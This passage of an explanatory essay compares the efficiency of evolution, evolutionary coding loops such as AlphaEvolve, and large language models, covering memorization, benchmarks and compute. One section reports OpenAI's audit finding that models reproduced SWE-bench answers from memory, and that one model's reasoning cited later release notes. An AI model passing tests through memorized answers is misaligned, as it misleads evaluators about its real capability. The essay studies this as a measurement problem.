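- When it changed every 40,000 generations, development produced all three targets and, less often, three insects that selection had never favoured.

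No rate of change led to all eight. For a while the population got better at producing both old and new insects, then it kept improving on the old ones but got worse at the new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting. The network had started recording coincidences in its three examples, such as two parts that happened to appear together.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried remedies that reduce over-fitting in neural networks. Adding random noise to the targets and penalizing strong connections each helped a little. The best remedy was a fitness penalty that pushed all connections towards zero equally, which removed the weakest ones. Since the weak connections mostly recorded coincidences, removing them let the parts combine in new ways, and development produced all eight insects. When the penalty was too large, the population learned nothing.

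As the connections evolved, the range of insects that developed from random embryos shrank from 65,536 possibilities (16 bits) to 16 (4 bits). A random search for a particular useful insect therefore needs about 4,096 times fewer tries, a saving of about 12 bits. In a separate test, Kouvaris and colleagues froze the connections and let only the embryo's starting pattern evolve. Populations with sparse networks reached new targets much faster than populations that had evolved without a penalty on connections.

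Evolving the connections behind these savings also took 9 million generations, with 150 rounds of 20,000 generations on each of three targets. The experiment also used environments chosen to share the same parts. The learned bias would be a handicap if the next environment rewarded half a wing, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. But any learner has this limitation, and generalizing from three examples to eight would presumably raise the population's score under Chollet's formula.

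*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) makes the more radical claim that networks of genes, chemical reactions or species can store patterns, generalize and solve difficult problems without any natural selection. Selection might then sometimes preserve adaptations that another process produced. In those cases, the achievement would belong partly to the other process, and natural selection's own score would have to fall even though the organisms were just as well adapted.

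### Valiant's account of what can evolve

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which biological mechanisms evolution could produce with a realistic number of organisms and generations. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats a mechanism as a function. It might take n conditions inside a cell, each either on or off, and determine whether the cell should make a certain protein. For each combination of conditions there is a best response, and together these responses make up the ideal function, f. The organism's actual function is r. If both take the value +1 for "make it" and −1 for "don't", the organism's performance is

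performance = sum of f(x) × r(x) × D(x) over all combinations of conditions x

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. An organism that responds correctly three quarters of the time scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of r, and the performance of each is estimated from a limited number of experiences. If any variants outperform r by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that performs about as well as r replaces it. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if, with high probability, this process gets arbitrarily close to any ideal function in the class from any starting point. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations may grow only as a fixed power of n and of the required accuracy, such as n² or n³, not exponentially.

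Valiant proves that evolution can find rules of the form "make the protein if conditions 1 and 4 are both on", provided that all combinations of conditions are equally common. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition, so with n possible conditions a rule has about n² variants. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ possible rules, but only about 10,000 variants to test at each step.

The route to the ideal rule can include mistakes that help for a while. Suppose the protein is useful only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all on, but the cell always makes it. The cell is then wrong seven times in eight. If a mutation makes production depend on condition 4, which is irrelevant, the cell makes the protein half the time and is wrong half the time. Selection therefore favours the irrelevant condition at first, and removes it once the rule includes the right ones.

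Some of the numbers that count as feasible here are very large. In Valiant's proof, each variant may have on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences, where n is the number of conditions and ε is the permitted error. For 100 conditions and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹⁸ experiences per variant, ignoring constant factors. The proof shows only that this many are enough, so fewer might do. Still, the result is better evidence that evolution can avoid exponential growth than that it is fast.

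Valiant also proves that some simple functions cannot evolve in this way. One example is a parity function, which depends on whether an odd or even number of conditions in some set are on. Suppose the right set is conditions 1, 3 and 4, and all combinations are equally common. A cell that uses any wrong set, even conditions 1 and 3, is right exactly half the time, so being close to the right answer brings no advantage. A learner that could examine individual cases would find the set quickly by treating the cases as simultaneous equations. For 100 conditions, slightly more than 100 cases would usually be enough.

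The two differ because Valiant's evolution receives only an overall score for each variant, whereas the other learner is told which cases the variant got wrong. His proof also covers mutation that isn't blind. In his model, mutation can be any random process that a computer could carry out in a feasible number of steps, and parity functions still can't evolve. Better-aimed variation can reduce the number of organisms evolution needs, but evolution still can't reach some targets if the process that generates the variants receives only their total scores.

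Valiant thinks that complex organisms arose in stages, each with a target that was evolvable given what earlier stages had produced. A few simple rules might evolve first, and their outputs could then serve as conditions for more complicated rules. Each stage has to be useful by itself. Like Watson, he thinks the difficulty of an evolutionary step depends on earlier evolution, but he attributes the right sequence of stages to a "serendipitous combination" of past results and environment.

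### Bacteria that evolved a faster switch

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) looked for improved variation in living organisms, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Through mutation, it can gain or lose the ability to produce large amounts of cellulose. Bacteria that produce it form a mat at the surface of the liquid they live in, where there is oxygen. Once a mat exists, mutants that don't produce cellulose can spread within it.

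The researchers required lineages of bacteria to switch repeatedly between producing cellulose and not producing it. They started a vial with cellulose producers, waited six days and looked for mutants that had stopped producing it. They used one colony of these mutants to start the next vial, where the bacteria had three days to evolve cellulose production again. Since each vial started from a single colony, every switch needed a new mutation. A lineage that failed to switch in time went extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The experiment ran for three years with four groups of eight lineages.

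Two of the groups evolved defects in DNA repair that raised the mutation rate across the whole genome by factors of 300 and 350. Another died out at the 48th switch. The remaining group completed 80 rounds of switching without a general rise in its mutation rate. Barnett and colleagues traced 548 mutations in this group, affecting 84 genes.

One gene accounted for 306 of the group's 520 successful switches. The bacteria had begun to gain and lose copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence within this gene. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, and seven is not a multiple of three, so an extra copy scrambles the rest of the gene and turns it off. Losing the copy turns the gene back on. Repeated sequences also make copying errors more likely, because the two strands of DNA can separate and rejoin out of step. Bacteria with five extra copies switched this gene on or off more than 10,000 times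 as often as their ancestor. As these switches became common, the share of lineages that died at each round fell from 26% to 10%.

The bacteria need only one ten-thousandth as many cells to find a mutation of this kind, an improvement of about 13 bits. The groups with defective DNA repair also need fewer cells per success, but they produce many more mutations of every other kind. Both the repeated sequence and the defective repair improve evolution's score if each organism counts as one evaluation, but only the repeated sequence clearly improves it if each mutation does.

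The experiment also shows how a useful bias can develop from mutations that are each useful immediately. Before the repeats became common, the gene had acquired 24 mutations, each producing a switch that its lineage needed at the time. Several of these also made the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often. Frequent reading makes copying errors more likely, so the bacteria became better at switching as a side effect of the earlier switches.

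Barnett and colleagues then made the task harder for 32 lineages that each started with one extra copy. They cut the populations to a thirtieth of their former size and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and none of these switched back in time. All later lineages descended from those that had instead gained three more copies, and after ten switches the survivors had eight extra copies on average.

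This bias is narrower than the one in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation. The bacteria became very good at returning to two states that selection had already favoured many times, which is closer to remembering than to generalizing. They also gained one broader benefit. When cells stopped producing cellulose by changing the number of repeats, 21% also had a second mutation, compared with 6% for other switches. Some of these second mutations improved growth, probably because cells that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways.

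### The objection that nothing looks ahead

Biologists have good reasons to doubt that selection often improves variation. Selection favours what helps now, so a mutation that would help only in a future environment may disappear before that environment arrives. Selection between whole lineages could preserve such mutations, but it is usually much weaker than selection between individuals. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge these doubts and call their regime "contrived" because they enforced competition between lineages. If they had not replaced extinct lineages, all four groups would have died out early. They think similar conditions apply to disease-causing bacteria, which have to survive repeated attacks by their hosts' immune systems.

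The simulation doesn't rely on competition between lineages, but it is contrived in another way, because the researchers built regularities into its environments. Both results depend on the future resembling the past. If the researchers had stopped requiring cellulose and started testing resistance to a new poison, the repeats would have been of little direct use.

Press coverage has sometimes obscured this limit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* presents the experiment as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. But the paper calls natural selection "a blind process", and Rainey refers only to "what appears to be 'foresight'" in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*.

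Neither case involves foresight, as the sceptics say, but that is a weak reason to deny that evolution learns. Kouvaris and colleagues point out that ordinary learning systems have no foresight either. Such systems find regularities in past examples and do well if the regularities continue. Someone who carries an umbrella in April because last April was wet is learning in the same way.

Yudkowsky's complaint that natural selection has to build every candidate still applies to the bacteria with the repeated sequence. Useful variants appear more often in these bacteria, so they produce fewer failed variants, but each variant is still tested by whether the bacterium carrying it lives or dies.

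Learned variation also does not change the historical totals. Any count of the organisms that lived and died during the evolution of the eye already includes the benefit of whatever biases evolution had acquired by then. If those biases were important, evolution would have needed even more organisms without them. Learned variation does change the explanation of the score, because evolution's efficiency is then not a fixed property of mutation and selection. The same process can become more efficient at some tasks as it goes on.

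### Letting a language model propose the changes

Programmers who simulate evolution on a computer can choose the source of variation. In recent systems, a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and computer code, proposes changes to programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two such systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch (published in *Nature* in January 2024), which is for mathematical discovery, and AlphaEvolve (June 2025). It also cites newer systems such as EvoX (March 2026).

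*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's method as a loop that mimics natural selection. In outline it works as follows:

1. A person describes the problem in words, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program.
2. The system takes some of the better programs found so far and asks the language model to change them.
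3. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs join the collection, and the system returns to step 2.

The collection must also stay varied, because a program with a middling score may contain the start of a better idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for this. One keeps several populations that evolve mostly apart. The other groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so that short programs don't compete with long ones.

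According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has improved the scheduling of work in data centres, the code for multiplying matrices and the design of computer circuits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems, including a version of the travelling-salesman problem.

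Other groups soon built open-source systems on the same plan, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests another, also called CodeEvolve, on nine problems. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of them, and it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six when all three ran with matched settings and budgets.

The comparison with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve is more useful for judging efficiency because the budgets were equal. A system that matches a published result may have needed far more or far fewer proposals than the original. CodeEvolve's lead over the other two also casts doubt on the idea that all the intelligence lies in the language model. If matched settings mean that the three systems used the same model, the lead must come from how CodeEvolve chooses programs, writes prompts and manages its populations.

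### What the language model adds

The most direct way to measure the model's contribution would be to replace its changes with random ones and leave the rest of the loop alone. CodeEvolve's comparison with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve can't measure that contribution, because all three use language models. A simple calculation shows why the difference between the model's changes and random ones could be enormous.

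Suppose a program is 1,000 characters long, and improving it requires replacing five particular characters with five others. With 95 characters on the keyboard, there are about 6 × 10²² ways to replace five characters. If only one of them works and partial changes are useless, random changes need about that many evaluations. A language model that suggests the right change once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 evaluations. Under the surplus formula, the model scores about 66 bits for this step.

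But if each of the five replacements helped on its own, the loop could make them one at a time. There are only 94,000 ways to change one character, so random changes would find all five in less than half a million tries. The model's advantage would then be a factor of a few hundred. Computer programs are usually closer to the first case, since making only part of a change tends to produce a program that doesn't run. A fair experiment would also use a more sensible kind of random change, such as swapping whole instructions, because random typing is an unusually weak baseline.

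One would also have to test the model without selection, by asking it for the same number of improvements to the starting program and keeping the best. If this worked nearly as well, the evolutionary loop would contribute little. If both the loop with random variation and the model alone failed, success would depend on combining the model with the loop, as solving checkers depended on having both a search and a table.

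Part of the model's advantage comes from information that is unavailable to natural selection. In Valiant's account, variation depends only on the current organism, and the environment provides only a total score. AlphaEvolve's model can read a description of the problem. If the description specified that the answer depended on whether an odd number of conditions were on, the model could write a program to solve the resulting equations, provided the program could examine individual cases. The model might then need only a few proposals to solve a parity problem that evolution in Valiant's account cannot solve.

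Somebody has to provide that information, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that guided it towards valid solutions. Many details of a problem became clear to them only after they had seen early results. Counting the proposals in the final, successful run would leave out this work, much as counting the bacteria that evolved to eat citrate leaves out the choice of conditions that favoured them.

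The choice between counting evaluations and counting time matters here, as it did for AlphaZero and Stockfish. Suppose the model takes ten seconds to write a proposal and a random change takes a microsecond. If scoring takes almost no time, the loop can try ten million random changes while the model writes one proposal, so the model saves time only if its proposals are more than ten million times as likely to succeed. If scoring takes an hour, as it might for a large simulation, the ten seconds hardly matter.

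AlphaEvolve passes a test that the conversational lookup table failed, which is whether a higher score reflects a better method. The table's score rose when memory became cheap, although its method of producing replies had not changed. AlphaEvolve needs fewer evaluations per success because its language model proposes better changes than random ones, and faster hardware alone would not reduce that number. Needing fewer evaluations is a good reason for a higher score, but the score belongs mainly to whatever produces the proposals. The word "evolution" covers both random variation and variation by a language model, so we can infer little from it about how intelligent either process is.

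The loop's own score also omits the earlier work behind its proposals. In Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation and in the bacteria, the same selection process produced the improved variation and then used it, so a full count of the organisms covers both. In AlphaEvolve's loop, selection changes the collection of programs, while the model's skill comes from earlier training on code that people wrote. A count of evaluations starts after that training, so a full account of what it took to make AlphaEvolve has to include training its language model and the months that experts spent on its instructions.

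## Whether large language models are lookup tables

If AlphaEvolve's language model only retrieves material from its training text, it resembles Block's machine, and most of the credit for its proposals belongs to the people who wrote that text. Critics say this about language models in general, including the chatbots that now hold the kind of open-ended conversation Block imagined.

Millière and Buckner (2024) reject the charge that large language models are lookup tables, but their paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, gives the fullest philosophical statement of it. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably learned from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), including dialogue from hundreds of millions of people and hundreds of thousands of academic publications. Neural networks can also memorize the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to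 learn. A language model might therefore answer most questions by closely reproducing passages from its training text. It would then deserve no more credit than a student who found the answer key online. Millière and Buckner propose treating such memorization as the null hypothesis, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out.

A system could predict the next token either by retrieving stored sequences or by working out what should come next. Critics commonly infer that large language models only repeat likely sequences from the fact that developers train them to predict the next token, but this training is compatible with either method. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds the same ambiguity in a well-known description of language models as systems that stitch together bits of text from their training data, which could describe the task correctly even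 if the models don't perform it that way.

### More prompts than a network can store

If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens can take (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, forms. Most are gibberish, but at four characters per token and Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰⁰, are plausible English. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if each reply took up only one bit, the network could not store a reply to every plausible prompt of 44 characters, or eight or nine words. This limit is lower than Shieber's, which assumed a store the size of the universe.

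This rules out a table with a separate entry for every prompt, but not a system that stores far fewer answers and gives the same one to many similar prompts. Yetman describes an English-French translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has stored *chaton* for "kitten" and has no entry for "kitty", but the two words share three pairs of letters, so it correctly returns *chaton*.

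Yetman himself thinks language models use internal representations, and he replies that the translator does too, since its stored letter pairs represent features of the input. He is right, but this standard for having representations is easy to meet. The translator would presumably also give *chaton* for "kitchen", which shares three letter pairs with "kitten" as well.

Answering by similarity lies between retrieving an answer and working it out, and Levesque assumed in his argument from addition that no such method exists. It works well where similar questions have similar answers, as they often do in small talk. It works badly for sums, because 7,823 + 4,567 looks almost the same as 7,823 + 4,568 but has a different answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues, much as Levesque did, that only a procedure could answer every arithmetic question. But that argument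 applies only to a system that gets the sums right, and one can't establish that a system does so by counting prompts.

### How much a network can memorize

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the storage capacity of small transformers by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits the network's predictions would save in compressing the sequences.

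They repeated this with more and more sequences until the total stopped rising. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. The networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the memory for each parameter added only 9% to what they could store.

The measured capacity depends on the method. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 to 0.83 for networks that memorized random labels. But even at the highest figure, a model can store far less than its training text contains. Morris and colleagues mention a model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits,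 or 3.6 gigabytes, if the figure holds for a network hundreds of times larger than the ones in the experiment. At four bits per token, its training text contains 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times as much.

The model therefore can't have memorized more than about one part in 2,000 of its training data. That limit is still roughly 7 billion tokens, or more than 50,000 books, so critics could be right that many of its answers come from memory.

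Morris and colleagues then trained networks on real text to see what happens when the data exceed a network's capacity. They counted information about a passage as memorized only if a better general model of the language would not have predicted it. Networks trained on little text memorized it. As the amount of text approached their capacity, they got worse at predicting new text. Once it exceeded their capacity, their predictions improved rapidly and they retained less about particular passages. The researchers suggest that a network without room to store every passage separately has to use the same information for several, which leads it to general patterns.

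Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on enough text completed passages from that text no more often than passages that were not in it. A model that reproduces a sentence may therefore have predicted it without memorizing it. But they had removed duplicates from the training text, whereas a famous speech or a popular piece of code may appear thousands of times on the internet. A model could memorize such a passage while retaining almost nothing of the average web page. Millière and Buckner mention lawsuits against OpenAI that document long passages its models reproduced word for word.

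The writer Ted Chiang has compared a language model to a blurry compressed photograph of the web, which would explain why its answers have new wording but no new content. Yetman accepts the comparison but denies that it is evidence against models having representations, because compressing text well requires finding its structure. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that even a program that makes zip files is sensitive to some structure, and that compressions differ in what they let one predict. A zip file of a thousand sums can restore those sums, but the rules of addition take up less space and also give the answers to other sums.

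Choi turns this contrast into an efficiency-based score, which he calls intelligence density:

intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's description in bits

Choi calculates that a table storing a reply to every 100-word conversation scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The score depends on the number of bits, not their price, so cheaper memory would not raise it. This avoids one problem of dividing by the cost of resources. But a trillion-parameter model that writes 1,000-token replies, at four bits per token, scores only 4,000 ÷ (1.6 × 10¹³), or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Choi gives a single logic gate a score of 0.25, which is a billion times higher.

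Choi therefore relies mainly on how the score changes. By his definition, a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit. But a program that prints sentences picked at random from a stored list of 1,000 also seems to pass, because each further sentence it prints multiplies the number of possible outputs by 1,000 without lengthening its description. Choi admits that a truly random source technically satisfies the condition and says that correctness has to exclude it, so judging a language model again depends on testing its answers.

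### Altering familiar problems

Researchers can test for retrieval by changing a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. A well-known trick question is whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the feathers instead weigh two kilograms, a model that retrieves the usual answer will still output that the weights are equal. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can fail on variations like this, and that trivial changes to a task sometimes make their performance collapse.

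Such failures are good evidence of some retrieval, but a system that only retrieved would solve almost none of the altered problems except by luck. Suppose a model solves 80% of the original problems and 60% of the altered ones. Memory could then explain about a quarter of its successes on the originals, but not the rest. This comparison requires both versions to be equally hard for someone who has seen neither, which researchers can check by giving them to people.

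People make similar mistakes. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, but nobody concludes from this that they can't reason at all. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models showed the same bias. Choi adds that someone who has memorized the multiplication table can still work out 743 × 862 on paper, so using stored answers shows little unless the person can't solve problems without them.

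Yetman describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed a model 60 colour names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the colour spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a new code but the colours kept their positions relative to each other, the figure was 36%. When they assigned codes to names at random, it fell to 13%.

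The rotated pairs were unlikely to be in the training text, so the model must have used the relations between colours. Copying the name of the nearest example would not have been enough, because the examples came from a different part of the spectrum. Accuracy was low, but the scoring was strict and counted "wine" as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) also argues against pure retrieval, using tasks that resemble invented languages.

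### Benchmark answers in the training data

Retrieval is a particular problem for public tests, because the questions and answers can end up in the training text. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and has to repair the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for knowledge of the answers.

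OpenAI used GPT‑5 to question the three models about each problem for 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original programmer's repair, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. GPT‑5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had a separate model check the strongest cases for leaks.

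This knowledge helps a model pass some of the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, require a specific function name that the problem never mentions. GPT‑5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes.

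About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score had recently reached 80.9%. Near 84%, a small improvement may come from remembering more answers rather than from better programming. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of the models' successes depended on memory, and being able to recite some repairs doesn't show that a model retrieved the rest.

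OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, for which no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. A clean test of retrieval needs problems that are new and correctly graded, and neither benchmark fully provides them.

### Networks that replace answers with procedures

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on millions of records of the board game Othello, each containing only a list of moves. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. According to Yetman, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% before, so it can't have been retrieving complete sequences.

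Later researchers found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed the part that recorded whose piece was on a square, the network chose moves that would be legal on the altered board. This shows that the network uses the information, which reading the activity alone could not show. But Millière and Buckner also report research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on many small, sometimes conflicting rules for particular situations rather than one compact procedure. The network seems to lie somewhere between a lookup table and a player who knows the rules.

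Other networks move further towards a general procedure as they train. Suppose a short program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, and the task is to find the value of *c*. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to solve such problems, first with shortcuts that depended on particular contents and later with a mechanism that follows the chain of assignments whatever the variables are called. Researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal states and observing how its answers changed.

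Machine-learning researchers call this kind of late change "grokking". It happens when a network that has already memorized its training examples starts to get new ones right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats it as a race between memorizing and generalizing. One example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A clock with 113 hours has 12,769 pairs of hours to add. A network trained on a third of them can get the other 8,500 or so right by learning the rule for clock addition, but not by storing the answers it has seen.

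Dividing achievement by the resources used to run a model can fail to distinguish retrieval from calculation. A standard transformer has the same number of parameters and performs the same number of operations per token before and after it changes from retrieving the answers to sums to calculating them. If it is tested only on sums it trained on, its score stays the same. On sums it has never seen, its score rises after the change because it answers more of them correctly, while the resources it uses stay the same.

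These examples come from small networks with narrow tasks. In large language models, stored facts and general procedures can coexist and interfere with each other. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that one mechanism handles logical arguments on any subject, but that other parts of the model can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. This would explain why a model can solve a new problem and then fail on a slightly altered version of a familiar one.

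### Words children hear and words models read

If language models are not lookup tables, anyone applying an efficiency-based definition still has to decide what to count against them. The models need far more text than children do. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses an estimate that an English-speaking child has received roughly 100 million words by about age 12. The 2024 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times as many.

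The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The model also learned about law, chemistry and programming in many languages, which no 12-year-old has done. The child learned what a cup is partly by picking one up, not only from words. Children may also be born with constraints that guide them to the right grammar, while a network usually starts with random parameters. Under Chollet's formula, any such constraints would count as priors and lower the child's score.

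The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child receives. Its two main tracks limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). A child receives the smaller amount in its first two to five years, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025). That paper also found that language models learned better when their memory of earlier words faded, as people's does, so storing less can help a learner with little data.

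The text isn't exactly what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first corpora was suitable for modelling a child's experience, though the organisers later raised the share of child-oriented text to 70%. *Baby Scale* (2026) used more realistic data, transcripts of videos recorded around individual children between 6 and 36 months old. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. Results also varied widely from one child's data to another's.

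These results suggest that developers need trillions of words more to give models broad knowledge than to teach them grammar. Most of this work has used English, but the project is expanding to other languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces this year's edition, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) sets a limit of 102 million words for Chinese.

Limiting the number of words in a model's training text doesn't limit the computation used in training. The model in *Filling in the Mechanisms* was trained on a corpus of about 100 million words, but its developers saved versions after as many as a billion tokens of training, presumably because the model went through the same text repeatedly. Chollet's formula would leave out most of the repetition because the information is no longer new, while a count of operations would include every pass.

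### Comparing training with a lifetime or with evolution

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens by Millière and Buckner's figures, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁴. Companies rarely publish these numbers for their strongest models, and the largest training runs of 2026 probably used much more computation.

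If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 6.3 × 10²³ in 20 years. Training the 8-billion-parameter model therefore took about as much computation as a person growing up, and training PaLM 2 took about 12 times as much. The models compare less well on energy. Millière and Buckner contrast the investment required to train GPT-4 with the brain's 20 watts. A body that uses 100 watts consumes about 17,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. If a data centre performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, training the smaller model takes a million kilowatt-hours, nearly 60 times as much.

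Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, objected to such comparisons in February 2026, after an interviewer asked him about the energy ChatGPT uses. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that people unfairly compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one query. He added that training a person takes 20 years of food. Fortune (2026) reports that he also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. His remarks drew criticism, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

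Altman is right that one shouldn't compare what it takes to make one system with what it takes to run another. Including earlier generations changes the comparison much more. If each of 100 billion people lived for 30 years, their brains performed about 10³⁵ operations in total. Cotra estimates that all animals' nervous systems performed 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. Compared with either figure, any language model looks extremely efficient.

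A reasonable argument for counting evolution is that a newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, whereas a network starts with random parameters that contain nothing useful. Some of the training computation may therefore do what evolution has already done for the child.

But the people whose lives Altman adds to the human total also produced the language, science and books that his company's models learn from. If evolution and history count toward the total for a person, they should also count toward the total for a model, because they were needed to produce its training text. Both totals are then about 10⁴¹, and the difference between a lifetime and a training run is negligible by comparison.

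Evolution also seems a poor match for training because it passes on far less information. Worden estimates that selection has put at most about 10 million bits of design into the brain, while the 2024 model could store 29 billion bits from its training text. Evolution supplied a way of learning, and the child fills in nearly everything else. Training is therefore more naturally compared with a lifetime of learning. The closest equivalent to evolution is the research that produced the transformer and its training methods, including all the failed experiments, although nobody has a good estimate of the resources that research used.

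### Spreading the cost over billions of replies

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it can spread the training over far more uses than a person's education gets. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token reply from the 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Training takes as many operations as 45 billion such replies, and after a billion replies it still accounts for 98% of the total operations.

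For comparison, suppose a person takes an hour to write a reply of the same length and writes 80,000 of them in a 40-year career. The figures below assume that the replies are equally good, which overrates a small model from 2024. On that assumption, the efficiency scores differ by the same factor as the resources.

| What is counted | Person | Model | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of language received | 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ | person, by a factor of 110,000 |
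| Energy used in learning (kWh) | 17,500 | 1 million | person, by a factor of nearly 60 |
| Operations for one reply, without learning | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | model, by a factor of 225,000 |
| Operations for learning and one reply | 6.3 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | about equal |
| Operations per reply, with learning spread over 80,000 replies and a billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | model, by a factor of about 16,000 |
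| Operations for one reply, with evolution charged to the person only | 10⁴¹ | 7.2 × 10²³ | model, by a factor of about 10¹⁷ |
| Operations for one reply, with evolution charged to both | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | about equal |

The comparison shifts by 22 orders of magnitude between the choice that most favours the person and the one that most favours the model.

If the resources used to train a model are divided among all its replies, its score rises simply because people use it more, as with the chess programs. The calculation also leaves out what people ask. A billion requests for the capital of France reduce the training resources per reply as much as a billion different problems do, although a table with one entry could answer all the requests about France.

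## Buying better answers with more computation

The comparison between a person and a language model assumed that every 1,000-token reply takes the same amount of computation. But developers can have a model use more computation on a hard question, and doing so has produced large improvements since 2024. The model may write pages of working before it answers, or answer the same question hundreds of times while a checking program looks for a correct answer. If this counts as brute force, the newest models resemble the thief who opens a safe by trying every combination.

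### More attempts and longer reasoning

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers call it repeated sampling when they exploit this by asking again and again. If each attempt has a probability p of success, independently of the others, then after k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

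In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts helped an open model fix real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

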